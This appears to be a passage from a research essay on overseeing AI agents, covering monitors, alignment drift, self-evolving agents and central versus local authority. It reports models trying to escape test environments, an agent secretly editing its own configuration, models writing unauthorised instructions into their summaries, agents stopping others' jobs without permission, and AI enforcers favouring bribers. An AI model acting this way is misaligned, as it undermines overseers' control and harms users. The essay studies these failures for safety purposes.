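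Monitors may also be able to learn more from a model's written reasoning. OpenAI researchers found in *Monitoring Monitorability* that they could make models easier to monitor by asking them follow-up questions and giving the monitor the reasoning behind the answers. A reviewer could do the same with a doubtful refund.

Problems are also being caught faster. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for models trying to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic found the earlier security incidents by searching old transcripts.

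Good results do not always come from the monitor. Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, made 720 attempts to hijack each of three Claude models in auto mode by hiding malicious instructions in material the models read. None succeeded. But even without auto mode, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, which is less than once in 720 attempts. The models' own resistance therefore explains most of the result, and the test provides little evidence of what auto mode's classifier would catch if that resistance failed.

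Nobody has yet shown whether these improvements will outpace the loss of older signals. UK AISI judged in May that the newer methods were not mature enough to compensate.

### A trial lasting months

Each existing experiment covers a single session or a single product. To find out whether people and monitors keep catching problems, researchers would have to follow the same overseers for perhaps six months while they supervised real agents with planted faults.

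The trial could randomly assign 60 trained reviewers to three groups. In the first group, each reviewer would supervise agents in a field they knew well. The second would work as a central desk and review whatever a monitor flagged, and the third would do the same with enforced breaks, rotation and regular practice without AI. The monitor would also judge the same cases alone. Every month, an independent team would add new kinds of fault that nobody had used to train or select the agents or the monitor. The researchers would count the faults caught and the harmless actions blocked, time each intervention, and test the reviewers' unaided skills at the start and end.

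Such a trial would take a lot of reviewing because real faults are rare. If one flag in 113 were real, a central reviewer who handled 240 flags a day would see about two faults a day. Distinguishing a 60% catch rate from a 50% one with the usual statistical confidence takes about 385 faults in each group, or roughly 190 days of one reviewer's work. Twenty reviewers could do that in two working weeks, although the researchers would need more time to allow for differences between reviewers.

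If the second group's catch rate and unaided skills fell steadily but the third group's did not, that would support Mitchell and colleagues' diagnosis and show that a central team can treat the problem. Brittle oversight would instead show up as a catch rate that held steady for familiar faults but collapsed for new ones, and the daily figures would not reveal the collapse. If the local experts still caught the new faults, the firm should give them the power to stop agents. If all three groups missed them, moving authority would not help, and the firm would have to restrict what its agents can do.

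## Do objectives drift in feedback loops, and does outside correction stop it?

An agent's objectives drift when something pulls them away from its overseers' aims faster than the overseers pull them back. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, turn this contest into an equation. Alignment, τ, runs from 0 to 1, T is the human effort that goes into steering and checking, and d is the drift pressure. Then

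rate of change of τ = T(1 − τ) − dτ.

Correction achieves less as alignment approaches 1, because there is less left to correct. Drift does less as alignment approaches 0, because there is less left to lose. The two balance at

τ = T/(T + d).

With T = 1 and d = 0.25, alignment settles at 0.8. If d rises to 1, it settles at 0.5, and the overseers would have to quadruple their effort to get back to 0.8. Very high alignment takes much more effort, since 0.9 requires T to be nine times d, and 0.99 requires 99 times d. If checking stops (T = 0), alignment decays towards zero, halving about every 2.8 units of time when d = 0.25.

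In this model, alignment declines gradually. Halving the effort from 1 to 0.5 when d is 0.25 lowers alignment from 0.8 to 0.67, and a firm that measured the decline could plan for it. Catalini and colleagues also warn of a "sudden systemic shock", but they argue for this in words and do not derive it from the equation. Work that nobody has verified can look sound until its defects surface, perhaps years later. In that case only the discovery of the decline would be sudden, but that is still dangerous for an overseer who relies on a good record.

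In the full model, drift pressure grows with the gap between what agents can do with few resources and what people have the resources to verify. Two feedback loops widen that gap. In the first, agents take over the routine work that junior staff used to learn from, so fewer people become good at checking. In the second, the remaining experts' corrections become training data, which lets agents take over more of the work. The hypothetical firm's five reviewers are in the second loop, because the firm trains its agents on their rulings.

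The first loop could make drift pressure rise abruptly, although alignment would still take time to fall. In the model, experience settles at a level proportional to practice, and the cost of a check is inversely proportional to experience, so halving practice doubles the cost. If checking many of the tasks costs just under what the firm will pay, a small loss of experience could push them all over that limit at the same time.

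Catalini and colleagues also assume that using AI to check AI multiplies the drift, because the two AIs share blind spots. A fourfold multiplier would raise d from 0.25 to 1 and lower alignment from 0.8 to 0.5, even though a larger share of the work would have passed a check. But they do not estimate the multiplier, and T includes only human effort. In Anthropic's test of single commands, a classifier that was itself a Claude model stopped far more dangerous commands than people did. A fairer model would let AI checks add to correction as well as to drift.

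### Stronger correction or better incentives

More checking reduces the remaining error in this model but never removes it. Qian (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Value*, reaches a similar result for a population of agents and adds a way to remove the error. The agents have different goals, and those that succeed in their environment receive more resources, so the population's average goal moves towards whatever succeeds. Overseers pull it back towards a target. The average settles at a distance from the target of

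Vg/γ,

where V is the variance of the agents' goals, g is how strongly the environment rewards a departure from the target, and γ is the strength of correction.

Suppose the firm gives more work to refund agents with better customer ratings, and generous agents get better ratings. The agents' approval rates have a standard deviation of four percentage points, so V is 16. Each extra point in an agent's approval rate adds five percentage points to the weekly growth rate of its share of the work, so g is 0.05. Selection then raises the average approval rate by 0.8 points a week. If the reviewers close a fifth of the gap between the average and the firm's policy each week, the average settles four points above the policy. Doubling that correction rate halves the gap to two points. If the firm stops allocating work by ratings, g falls to zero and even weak correction eventually closes the gap.

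Qian acknowledges that the algebra is textbook control theory. It has the same form as the algebra behind the constant gap that reviewers' delayed corrections left in an earlier section. Qian's contribution is to conclude from it that firms should fix what they reward before spending more on oversight. This advice is hard to follow, since a firm that knew exactly how to reward good decisions would already have solved much of the problem.

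The formula did badly when Qian tested it on a population of agents based on Claude Opus 4.8. Across 72 runs, the agents' goals converged, although the formula assumes they stay varied. Changing the incentives or the correction either switched the whole population to a different goal or had almost no effect. Qian therefore withdrew the formula as a description of real AI populations. In an exploratory comparison near the point where the population switches goals, weakening the harmful incentive brought every run into full alignment, while strengthening correction had no effect.

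That comparison favours incentives, but Qian did not plan it as a test. The switching matters more for brittleness. Both equations describe gradual change, whereas these agents switched abruptly, so an overseer who extrapolated from the effects of small changes could have missed the point at which a slightly larger change would make them switch.

### Agents that rewrite themselves

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, looked for drift in agents that improve themselves by retraining the underlying model, accumulating memories, making or adopting tools, or reorganising the steps of a workflow. Nobody was trying to corrupt the agents, and most of the improvement methods came from earlier research that aimed only to improve performance.

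In the memory test, a coding agent drew lessons from three rounds of ordinary programming problems and then received requests for harmful code. In a separate test, customer-facing agents received records of past cases and the feedback on each. In the workflow test, software rearranged an agent's steps over 20 rounds to improve its programming score. The simple fixes in the table were instructions, such as telling the agent to treat its memories as references, not rules.

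| Route and measure | Before | After | With a simple fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: harmful coding requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory: harmful coding requests that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Memory: customer cases handled against someone's interests | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Workflow: harmful coding requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: harmful coding requests that succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

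The fixes restored about 28% of the refusals lost through memory and 24% of those lost through workflow changes. The new workflow, which made three attempts at each problem and chose the best, looked harmless. But it tended to choose the most detailed attempt, which for a harmful request was often the most harmful.

Retraining had a similar effect. Models that trained by solving problems they had written became less safe, even when the problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. Further safety training raised one model's safety score from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its score before self-training. An agent that learned to operate a computer stopped avoiding phishing sites.

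The results for tools are alarming but don't show drift, because they include no earlier measurement for comparison. Agents that made a tool for one task and reused it in a riskier one acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. When Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in popular software projects, the best of six models rejected only 7.3% of them. When told to check for safety first, that model rejected 69%. This was the most successful of the fixes, perhaps because the agent still had the ability to check and only needed a reminder.

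Shao and colleagues also found that safety declined gradually over 200 steps of retraining, much as Catalini and colleagues' equation would suggest. In a customer-service agent with a growing memory, safety was stable for 50 rounds but had collapsed by round 60. The logs show that, between those rounds, the agent granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating for it, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings.

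This is the clearest evidence of brittleness in a feedback loop, since the agent failed without warning after a good record, but it is thin. Shao and colleagues tested the agent on only ten questions every ten rounds, so a single answer moved the score by ten points, and the customers were simulated. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers wrote the histories behind the 71.8% figure themselves.

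The refund case shows that feedback from outside the agent does not always correct it. The rating measured how pleased the customer was, not whether the refund was right, so more ratings of the same kind would have strengthened the mistake. A reviewer who checked that one refund against the firm's policy could have stopped the agent from storing the bad lesson.

### Must a closed society of agents become unsafe?

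Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) go further in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, claiming that drift is unavoidable without outside correction. They argue that a society of agents cannot keep improving itself, remain isolated and stay safe all at once.

Their proof represents human standards as a target distribution, which gives every possible output the probability it ought to have. The agents are less safe the further their outputs are from this target. In each round, the agents generate N examples, filter them by their own criteria and train on those that remain. Isolation means the next version of the society depends only on the current one, so no new information about the target enters.

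The first step uses the data processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory. It says that processing a message cannot add information about its source. If I is the information that a version of the society carries about human standards, then

I(next version) ≤ I(current version).

The two sides of the inequality can be equal. Agents that copied themselves exactly would lose no information, however many rounds they ran. Agents that kept an unalterable copy of their original rules would also keep the information in those rules, even if they changed in other ways.

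Information about human values is also different from good behaviour. An agent could know exactly what people value and do the opposite. Another could start with a rule book that it often broke, then train itself to follow the rules. It would become safer without learning anything new about human values, which is consistent with the inequality.

Wang and colleagues therefore need a second step for rare behaviour. If a behaviour has probability p, the chance that N examples all lack it is (1 − p)ᴺ. Suppose one in 1,000 of a refund agent's practice examples shows it passing a bereaved customer to a human colleague. With 1,000 examples a round, about 37% of rounds would lack that behaviour. With 10,000 examples a round, almost none would.

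A missing example does not by itself make an agent forget. Wang and colleagues assume that if neither the behaviour nor anything close to it appears in a round, its expected probability shrinks by a fixed fraction, apart from a small error term. At 10% a round, seven such rounds would leave about 48% of the original probability, unless other rounds restored it. This may well happen in practice, but it does not follow from the inequality. A model might equally retain the behaviour because it has learned a general rule about distressed customers.

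The theorem also starts from a society that has almost stopped producing something people value. Wang and colleagues conclude from it that isolated societies "typically" move away from safety, which is much weaker than their claim that a safe isolated society is impossible. Their measure treats any loss of variety as a loss of safety. For example, agents that answered every question with the same polite refusal would score badly, although they would harm nobody.

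### Twenty rounds in isolation

Wang and colleagues ran two small closed systems of agents based on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, for 20 rounds each. In the first, one agent set questions, another answered them, and each learned from the other's performance. In the second, agents discussed a topic and stored summaries in memory.

After each round, the researchers tried to extract answers to 50 harmful requests with an automated attack. Another model rated the harmfulness of the replies from 1 to 5. In the question-setting system, the rating rose from 3.6 to 4.1 and the attack succeeded more often. Both systems also became less accurate on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions on subjects such as health and law. Accuracy fell faster in the memory system, perhaps because the agents' summaries repeated and reinforced one another's mistakes.

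The results agree with the theorem's direction, but they cannot show how much of the decline came from isolation, because the study had no matching system with outside correction. Further training can weaken a model's safeguards even when people choose the training data. The attack was also producing quite harmful answers from the start, with a rating of 3.6, so the experiment shows a weak defence getting somewhat weaker. Wang and colleagues propose remedies, including an outside verifier that removes bad examples before training, regular injections of real-world data, and rollback to a safe version, but did not test them.

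### Was Moltbook a closed society?

Wang and colleagues' other evidence comes from Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that they treat as a closed society. They describe agents that founded a religion called Crustafarianism, praised a call to break free of human control and added detail to a plan for destroying civilisation. They read these episodes as the decay that the theorem predicts.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) found that people were heavily involved in Moltbook. Its agents normally wake at regular intervals of four hours or more, and a person who prompts an agent disturbs that rhythm. To detect this, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between each agent's posts by their average. An agent with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours scores about 0.2, while one with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours scores more than 1.

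Li classed 15.3% of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts as autonomous (scores below 0.5) and 54.8% as human-influenced (scores above 1). The rest were unclear. Li also traced six phenomena that had attracted wide attention. None began with a clearly autonomous agent, and the platform's design had encouraged one of them.

Li checked the method using a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the shutdown, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This suggests that agents with irregular timing had attentive owners. It does not prove that the owners wrote the posts, and technical faults could also disturb an agent's timing. Li's scores did not correlate with promotional content or with the kind of owner.

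*When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) also describes human influence that post times cannot reveal. People write the files that set each agent's personality, beliefs and posting rules, so an agent may be carrying out its owner's idea even if its timing is perfect. People can also post through an agent's account. 10a Labs classified 18.3% of 228,684 posts as harmful, most of them manipulative, and points out that a malicious instruction endangers an agent that follows it, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

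That is a good reason to worry about Moltbook, but it counts against using the site as evidence for the theorem. If people supplied much of the harmful material, the site was not isolated, and outside influence was part of the problem. Wang and colleagues' examples also do not show that anyone retrained the agents' models on the posts, which is the process the theorem describes. Li found that 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post, so long exchanges in which agents might have weakened one another's safeguards were also rare.

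Some agents corrected one another. In a case that Wang and colleagues call a "collusion attack", an agent published what looked like a secret access key. Others joked about it but also warned readers not to use the key and advised replacing it at once.

### The file that nobody checked

Sheth and colleagues describe a case of drift in ordinary use, in which an OpenClaw agent edited its own configuration file and nobody noticed for two weeks. The agent and the people who were supposed to direct it wrote in the same file, so a reader could not easily separate the owner's wishes from the agent's additions. In Catalini and colleagues' equation, T was zero for those two weeks. The failure needed no subtle deception, and a program that compared the file each morning with a copy the agent could not edit would have revealed the first change within a day.

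*OpenAI’s models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since found a similar problem during training, with some models writing unauthorised instructions into their own compaction summaries. OpenAI found 27 such summaries in one training run of an unreleased model, and at least one of the false instructions affected later behaviour. In the case of the deleted emails, the summary lost an instruction, whereas these summaries added instructions that nobody had given. The count of 27 does not show how common this was, but it does show that the OpenClaw agent was not the only one whose summaries changed its instructions.

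Evidence from everyday use is scarce. *Agents of Chaos*, a study of agents in realistic settings, notes that little is known about how agents fail when they run continuously and can modify themselves. Owners who never compare their agents' files with the originals will not report a change, so the known cases may be a small part of the total.

### What counts as outside

Together, the experiments give good reason to expect drift in a loop that nobody corrects, though the theorem does not make it inevitable. They also suggest that correction works only if it comes from something the loop cannot change and concerns what the overseers care about. The customer's rating came from a source the loop could not change, but it did not concern what the overseers cared about.

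A saved copy of the original rules can meet both without a person in the loop, but someone still has to revise it when an open-ended agent encounters situations that the people who wrote the rules never imagined.

This supports human oversight but leaves open whether it should be central. The five human reviewers can also be part of the feedback loop. If the monitor learns from their rulings to accept looser refunds, they will see fewer flags and may think that things are improving. They need a fixed point of comparison, such as a dated copy of the refund policy or the warehouse's record of returned goods, and local managers would need one too.

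The equations also leave the choice open, because T measures the amount of correction, not who supplies it. If there are several correctors, they have to agree on the target. If two equally active teams pull the refund agents towards approval rates of 80% and 90%, the agents will settle near 85%, which neither team wants. A single team avoids that conflict, but any mistake in its standard reaches every agent.

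### Varying the dose and the source

An experiment could vary the amount and the source of correction separately. Researchers would run many copies of a refund agent that learns from its own cases, for 100 rounds of 200 cases each. They would correct 0%, 1%, 5% or 20% of the cases, depending on the run. The corrections would come from a frozen copy of the original policy, a monitor that trains alongside the agents, a central desk of human reviewers, or local staff who can inspect the returned goods. Half the runs in each group would reward good customer ratings, and half would reward decisions that matched the policy.

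*A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (Jiang, 2026) calls for comparing self-improving agents with agents that have the same budget but do not improve themselves. The experiment would need this comparison group to separate the effects of self-improvement from those of extra computing. The agents must also have no influence over the test questions, or they could raise their scores by choosing easy ones. If the true failure rate is 20%, the margin of error is about 25 percentage points either way with ten questions and about four with 400, which is precise enough to distinguish a gradual decline from a collapse.

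A single unlucky event can strongly affect memory, so each combination of amount and source would need perhaps 20 runs. At two minutes a case, the two human groups would take about 6,900 hours, or roughly a year's work for four people. A large AI developer could afford that, and a smaller trial could leave out the 20% level, which accounts for most of the hours.

If correcting 1% of cases held alignment at 0.5, Catalini and colleagues' equation predicts about 0.83 at 5% and 0.95 at 20%. If alignment instead jumped from almost none to almost full between two correction levels, that would suggest a threshold, and so brittleness. If agents under the frozen policy stayed safe and kept improving for all 100 rounds, that would be a counterexample to the claim that a closed loop must decay. If ratings still corrupted the agents when 20% of cases were corrected, but agents rewarded for following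 the policy stayed aligned when only 1% were, Qian's advice to start with incentives would have much better support.

The central desk and the local staff would correct the same number of cases, so a difference between their agents would reflect what each group could see and how consistently it judged cases. The researchers could separate those explanations by giving both groups some cases with identical evidence. If the local staff's advantage disappeared on those cases, the firm could send the warehouse's evidence to its central reviewers and let them keep their authority.

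## Is central or local authority safer in complex systems?

Central reviewers who have the warehouse's evidence may judge a single refund well. But when several small faults combine and spread within minutes, someone has to understand the problem and act at once. Since the 1980s, researchers who study industrial accidents have disagreed about whether that person should be at the top of the organisation or close to the equipment.

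### Perrow's dilemma

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow classified systems by two properties. Interactions are complex if parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. Coupling is tight if each step follows the last so quickly, and in such a fixed order, that nobody can pause or improvise. In a system with both properties, a few small failures can become a disaster before anyone understands them. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, even if they are rare.

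The encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* explains that tight coupling and complex interactions place conflicting demands on authority. Tight coupling requires central decisions, because events move fast and only the top of the organisation can see the whole system. But when small failures combine in complex ways, only the operators on the spot can work out how, so decisions also have to be local.

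| | Simple interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Loose coupling | Post office: either kind of authority works | University: local authority |
| Tight coupling | Dam: central authority | Nuclear plant: needs both |

According to *Accidents, Normal*, the only clear solution is to redesign the system to be simpler or slower, which makes it less efficient. Risky systems tended to be too centralised because designers and managers prefer to keep power at the top, although fast central responses had advantages.

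Perrow developed the theory from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Four failures interacted, and the operators could easily have handled any one of them on its own. A presidential commission found that more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, with no way to suppress the unimportant ones. One valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators followed their training and cut back the emergency cooling water, which made things worse. Over half of the core melted, and the rest might have melted too if someone who arrived about two hours later had not seen what was wrong.

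This accident does not clearly favour either kind of authority. The operators were at the plant, but they saw it only through the instruments in a central control room. The hypothetical firm's five reviewers could face a similar problem. If one corrupted data feed set off 100 flags in a minute, the reviewers would need 40 minutes to check them at their usual rate of 150 an hour. Each flag might also look like a separate fault.

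### Authority on an aircraft carrier

Other researchers looked for organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, studied flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers. They write that the work is so complicated that nobody on or off the ship can know every task involved. A carrier has a steep hierarchy on paper, but the researchers were surprised by how flexibly the crew worked from day to day.

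Studies like this led to the idea that authority can move. Commanders set the goals and the training, but in an emergency the decision passes to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank. APSF (2003), a US foundation for patient safety in anaesthesia, describes the same principle in its newsletter, with a naval battle group as the example. If this works, an organisation can escape Perrow's dilemma by centralising authority at some times and leaving it local at others.

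The newsletter also describes how quickly the arrangement can fail. Giving junior staff the right to object achieves little if they are reluctant to use it. In 2001, a sonar operator and a technician aboard the submarine USS Greeneville did not question their captain's actions, although their jobs required them to, and the submarine surfaced into a Japanese training ship, killing nine people.

### Leveson's objections to both schools

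The safety engineer Nancy Leveson thinks both schools oversimplify. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that the carrier studies do not rebut Perrow's argument, because carriers are not tightly coupled. In peacetime, a carrier can delay its aircraft or send them elsewhere. Air traffic control, another favourite example of high-reliability researchers, is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into separate sectors and kept aircraft far apart.

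Dulac and colleagues also point out that the crew's local authority is limited. Even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing, but that sailor cannot order one. The rule makes sense because aborting a landing unnecessarily wastes fuel and time, while allowing a bad one can kill people. The firm could copy it by letting any employee pause an agent but only the five reviewers restart it. This would work less well for agents that do damage if they stop halfway through a job.

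Wider local authority can cause accidents. Dulac and colleagues cite the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. The ship's designers, the harbour planners, the cargo managers and the people who set the timetable each made decisions without knowing how they would affect the others. Something similar could happen in the firm if the refunds manager let agents pay before goods came back, while the warehouse manager cut inspections to one parcel in ten. Each change might be reasonable if the other department kept checking, but together they would leave most refunds unchecked.

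They argue that Perrow was too pessimistic because the only safety measure he considered was redundancy, meaning backup parts and extra safety devices. These can add complexity and cause accidents. In 1966, a piece of metal that engineers had added to a Michigan reactor for safety broke off and blocked the coolant. But engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or loosen its coupling. They can also limit the harm without predicting every cause, as shipbuilders do when they provide lifeboats.

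The firm could loosen the coupling by holding each large payment for a day. The delay would give local staff time to understand an odd case and central reviewers time to check whether other departments had the same problem. This might improve safety more than moving authority from one group to the other.

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) apply Leveson's method of safety analysis to AI in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. The method treats an accident as a failure of control in the whole system, which can happen even when every part works as intended. They concentrate on a simple arrangement with one controller and leave systems with many agents or no single controller mostly to later work. Supporters of central and distributed oversight disagree most about those systems.

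### Trading at machine speed

Events in electronic markets can move too fast for anyone to intervene, whether centrally or locally. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, in what became known as the flash crash. According to the official report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the crash developed after a large investor in an already nervous market started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

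This rule created a feedback loop. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and passed them rapidly to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Their trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster. If volume had doubled from 100,000 contracts a minute to 200,000, the program's target would have risen from 9,000 to 18,000, even without new buyers who intended to hold the contracts.

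At 2:45:28 pm, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned and the price began to recover. The safeguard could work because all trading in the contract passed through that exchange, whereas the loop would have continued if only one trader had stopped.

However, the pause covered only one market. Many individual shares kept falling elsewhere, and more than 20,000 trades took place at prices over 60% away from the shares' values moments before. US regulators later introduced circuit breakers for individual shares that applied across markets.

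China's experience in January 2016 shows that a central rule for halting trading can also make a panic worse. A new rule paused trading for 15 minutes if an index of 300 large companies moved by 5%, and closed the market for the day if it moved by 7%. Falling prices triggered both limits on 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, and again on 7 January, when the market closed less than half an hour after opening. The regulator suspended the rule from the next day. Its spokesman said the rule was not the main cause of the fall but had a "magnet effect", because investors hurried to sell as prices approached the limit.

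Investors were also worried about China's currency and the expected end of a ban on sales by large shareholders, so nobody can say how far prices would have fallen without the rule. But the rule gave investors a reason to sell quickly after the first pause, because a further fall of only two percentage points would stop trading until the next day. The pause in Chicago, by contrast, lasted five seconds.

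The firm could make the same mistake. If its staff knew that all refunds would stop once the day's total reached £20,000, they might rush their own customers' refunds through as the total got close. Tomašev and colleagues would keep such thresholds secret, which might help. Making pauses shorter would also give people less reason to fear one.

### When nobody checks the whole

In experiments with AI agents, researchers can change who has authority while keeping the task the same. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team in which a manager divided the work among eight coders. All the agents used the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

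The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient, but it could not do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them. At $4,000 for each patient treated and $500 for each one discharged, the average would be at least $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost.

Teams usually gave less weight to safety. With Claude Mythos Preview, teams caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than single agents did. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and about one point with Claude Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. A firm therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or from tests of the same team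 on another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap between teams and single agents to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it would miss patients, and to fix it if they did notice. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but the link was weaker on the news task. The agents in these teams had the power to prevent harm, as peer oversight guarantees some agent will, but they often did not use it.

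Many obvious remedies failed to close the gap reliably. These included reviews by specialists, fellow coders or the manager, telling every coder to take personal responsibility for safety, and telling coders to report their concerns to the manager.

In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole team and named one coder as safety lead, with the power to change any part of the program. On the sepsis task, this raised the share of cases caught by an estimated 32 percentage points compared with an ordinary team. The lead alone added 26 points and the specification alone added 15.

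This supports giving one agent responsibility for the whole result, but not sending every concern to the top. The safety lead worked among the coders and could fix faults directly, while the manager could only read the files and give instructions. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models and used a single agent's behaviour as their standard of safety, so the experiment cannot show that a central human team would do better than local staff.

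### One agent for everyone or one each

The coders shared a goal, but agents that work for different people may not. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent that served every user with teams that had a separate agent for each user. It tested five models on 77 scenarios in which users competed for something limited, such as a computing budget or a doctor's time. On average, the single agent did better in all four settings. The table gives Claude Opus 5's results in three of them, as percentages of the best possible outcome or, for the clinic, of patients handled successfully.

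| Shared resource | One agent for all | One agent each | One agent each, with the best remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | Better than one agent for all with 4 or 8 users |
| Queue for software changes | 92% | 81% | 97% |
| Clinic appointments | 84.3% | 70.5% | 95.3% |

In the budget setting, agents often did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66% of agents took some action in teams of four, but only 10% did in teams of 16. Agents based on some other models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission several times in each run. Adding a leader improved results at every team size, even when the leader could only give advice.

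Other settings did not need a leader. In the software queue, Opus 5 agents did about as well without one once they knew which changes the release manager considered most important. At the clinic, an urgent patient could be seen only if an agent moved someone else's routine appointment. The agents did much better when told to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from other callers, and finish the booking before ending the call. Paliskara and colleagues report results with these instructions only for the teams, so the single agent might have improved with them too.

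In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, and one user made a specific request, such as eating early because of medication. The agent that placed the order or booking often did so before it had read the request. Someone had sent that agent the request in 94% to 99% of the runs in which an agent placed an order or booking, but the request was in the agent's working memory beforehand in only 47% to 67% of those runs. Letting only a leader place the order did not help. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with software that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 honoured the request in 73% of them, compared with 46% in an ordinary rerun.

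These results mostly concern how well agents shared resources, and only some scenarios involved safety. They suggest that groups need common priorities and a way to make agents act on what they know. A central agent can supply both, but so can a written rule that local agents follow.

### An enforcer who takes payments

Central authority is more dangerous if the agent enforcing the rules can gain by bending them. In *When Transparency Backfires*, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) ran 4,320 five-player games in which all or nearly all the players were AI agents. In each of 15 rounds, every player received 10 points and could put some into a common pool. In one version, each point in the pool gave every player 0.3 points, so contributing a point left the contributor 0.7 points worse off and the group 0.5 points better off. One player, the leader, could fine the others for contributing too little.

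In some games, players could also send the leader private payments, but accepting one did not oblige the leader to do anything in return. Leaders based on GPT-5.6 Luna that had been told only to maximise their own earnings still fined non-contributors who offered a payment less, an average of 1.8 points compared with 7.7 for those who offered nothing. Leaders told to put the group's earnings first imposed smaller fines but also favoured non-contributors who offered a payment, fining them an average of 0.7 points compared with 2.3 for those who offered nothing.

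Players based on Claude Haiku 5.5 rarely offered payments, but their leaders often imposed fines that cost the group more than the extra cooperation was worth. An incorruptible enforcer can therefore still harm the group by punishing too much.

Baltaji and Varshney then added a player who never contributed and offered the leader one point every round. Publishing the contributions, payments and fines lowered group earnings by 4.5% to 15.2% in five of six comparisons and made no significant difference in the sixth, although they had expected that it might protect the group. In the GPT-5.6 Luna groups, the other players' offers to the leader rose nine- to sixteen-fold, perhaps because they could see from the published record that payments worked.

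The players could see what the leader did but could not overrule or replace the leader. Publishing records does not fix that weakness in this form of central authority. In the firm, an auditor who found that reviewers were favouring one department's agents would need the power to reverse their decisions. In one case without the planted free rider, transparency did raise earnings, by 9.1% among Claude Haiku 5.5 players whose leader put the group first.

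### When agents police one another

Agents could instead enforce rules by refusing to deal with agents that break them. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) simulated 100 farms run by AI agents, half growing barley and half growing hops. A barley farm and a hops farm had to trade to make beer. Each then divided its beer between humans and its own expansion. Farms that invested more in expansion took over more of the 40 farms that changed hands each round, so competition favoured those that gave humans less.

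Every agent followed a short written constitution that its trading partners could read. The agents revised their constitutions after each round, and sometimes the simulation replaced a rule at random. Chassang ran 100 rounds ten times for each of four starting constitutions:

| Starting constitution | Share of beer given to humans | Units given to humans |
|---|---|---|
| Give humans at least half | 13.9% | 2,371 |
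| Also refuse to trade with farms that do not share | 21.6% | 3,412 |
| Also refuse farms that are not selective about their partners | 26.7% | 3,472 |
| Relax these rules when sharing becomes rare | 33.0% | 4,334 |

The strictest rule, in the third row, raised humans' share of the beer but hardly increased the amount they got, because farms rejected so many trades that they made less beer. It lasted longer than the first two rules but collapsed more steeply once enough selfish farms appeared.

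Chassang's equations explain the steep fall. Suppose strict farms give half their beer to humans and trade only with each other, while selfish farms keep all their beer but can trade only with other selfish farms. If 30% of farms are selfish, a strict farm finds a partner 70% of the time and invests half its beer, so it has an average of 0.35 to grow with. A selfish farm finds a partner 30% of the time and invests everything, so it has 0.30. Strict farms therefore become more common. If 40% are selfish, the figures become 0.30 and 0.40, and the selfish farms take over. The advantage switches when a third of farms are selfish.

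Mutual enforcement is brittle in the strict sense, because it works well up to the tipping point and then drives out the farms that enforce it. The flexible constitution in the last row reduces the problem by making farms less generous and less selective when they are outnumbered, so more of them survive. But the share of beer for humans still declined over time under all four constitutions.

The flexible constitution also depended on a central source of information. It required agents to adjust their rules according to the average share all farms had given to humans in the previous round, which no farm could have worked out alone. Chassang adds that mutual enforcement needs production to stay decentralised, because a farm that could make beer by itself would have no reason to fear a boycott.

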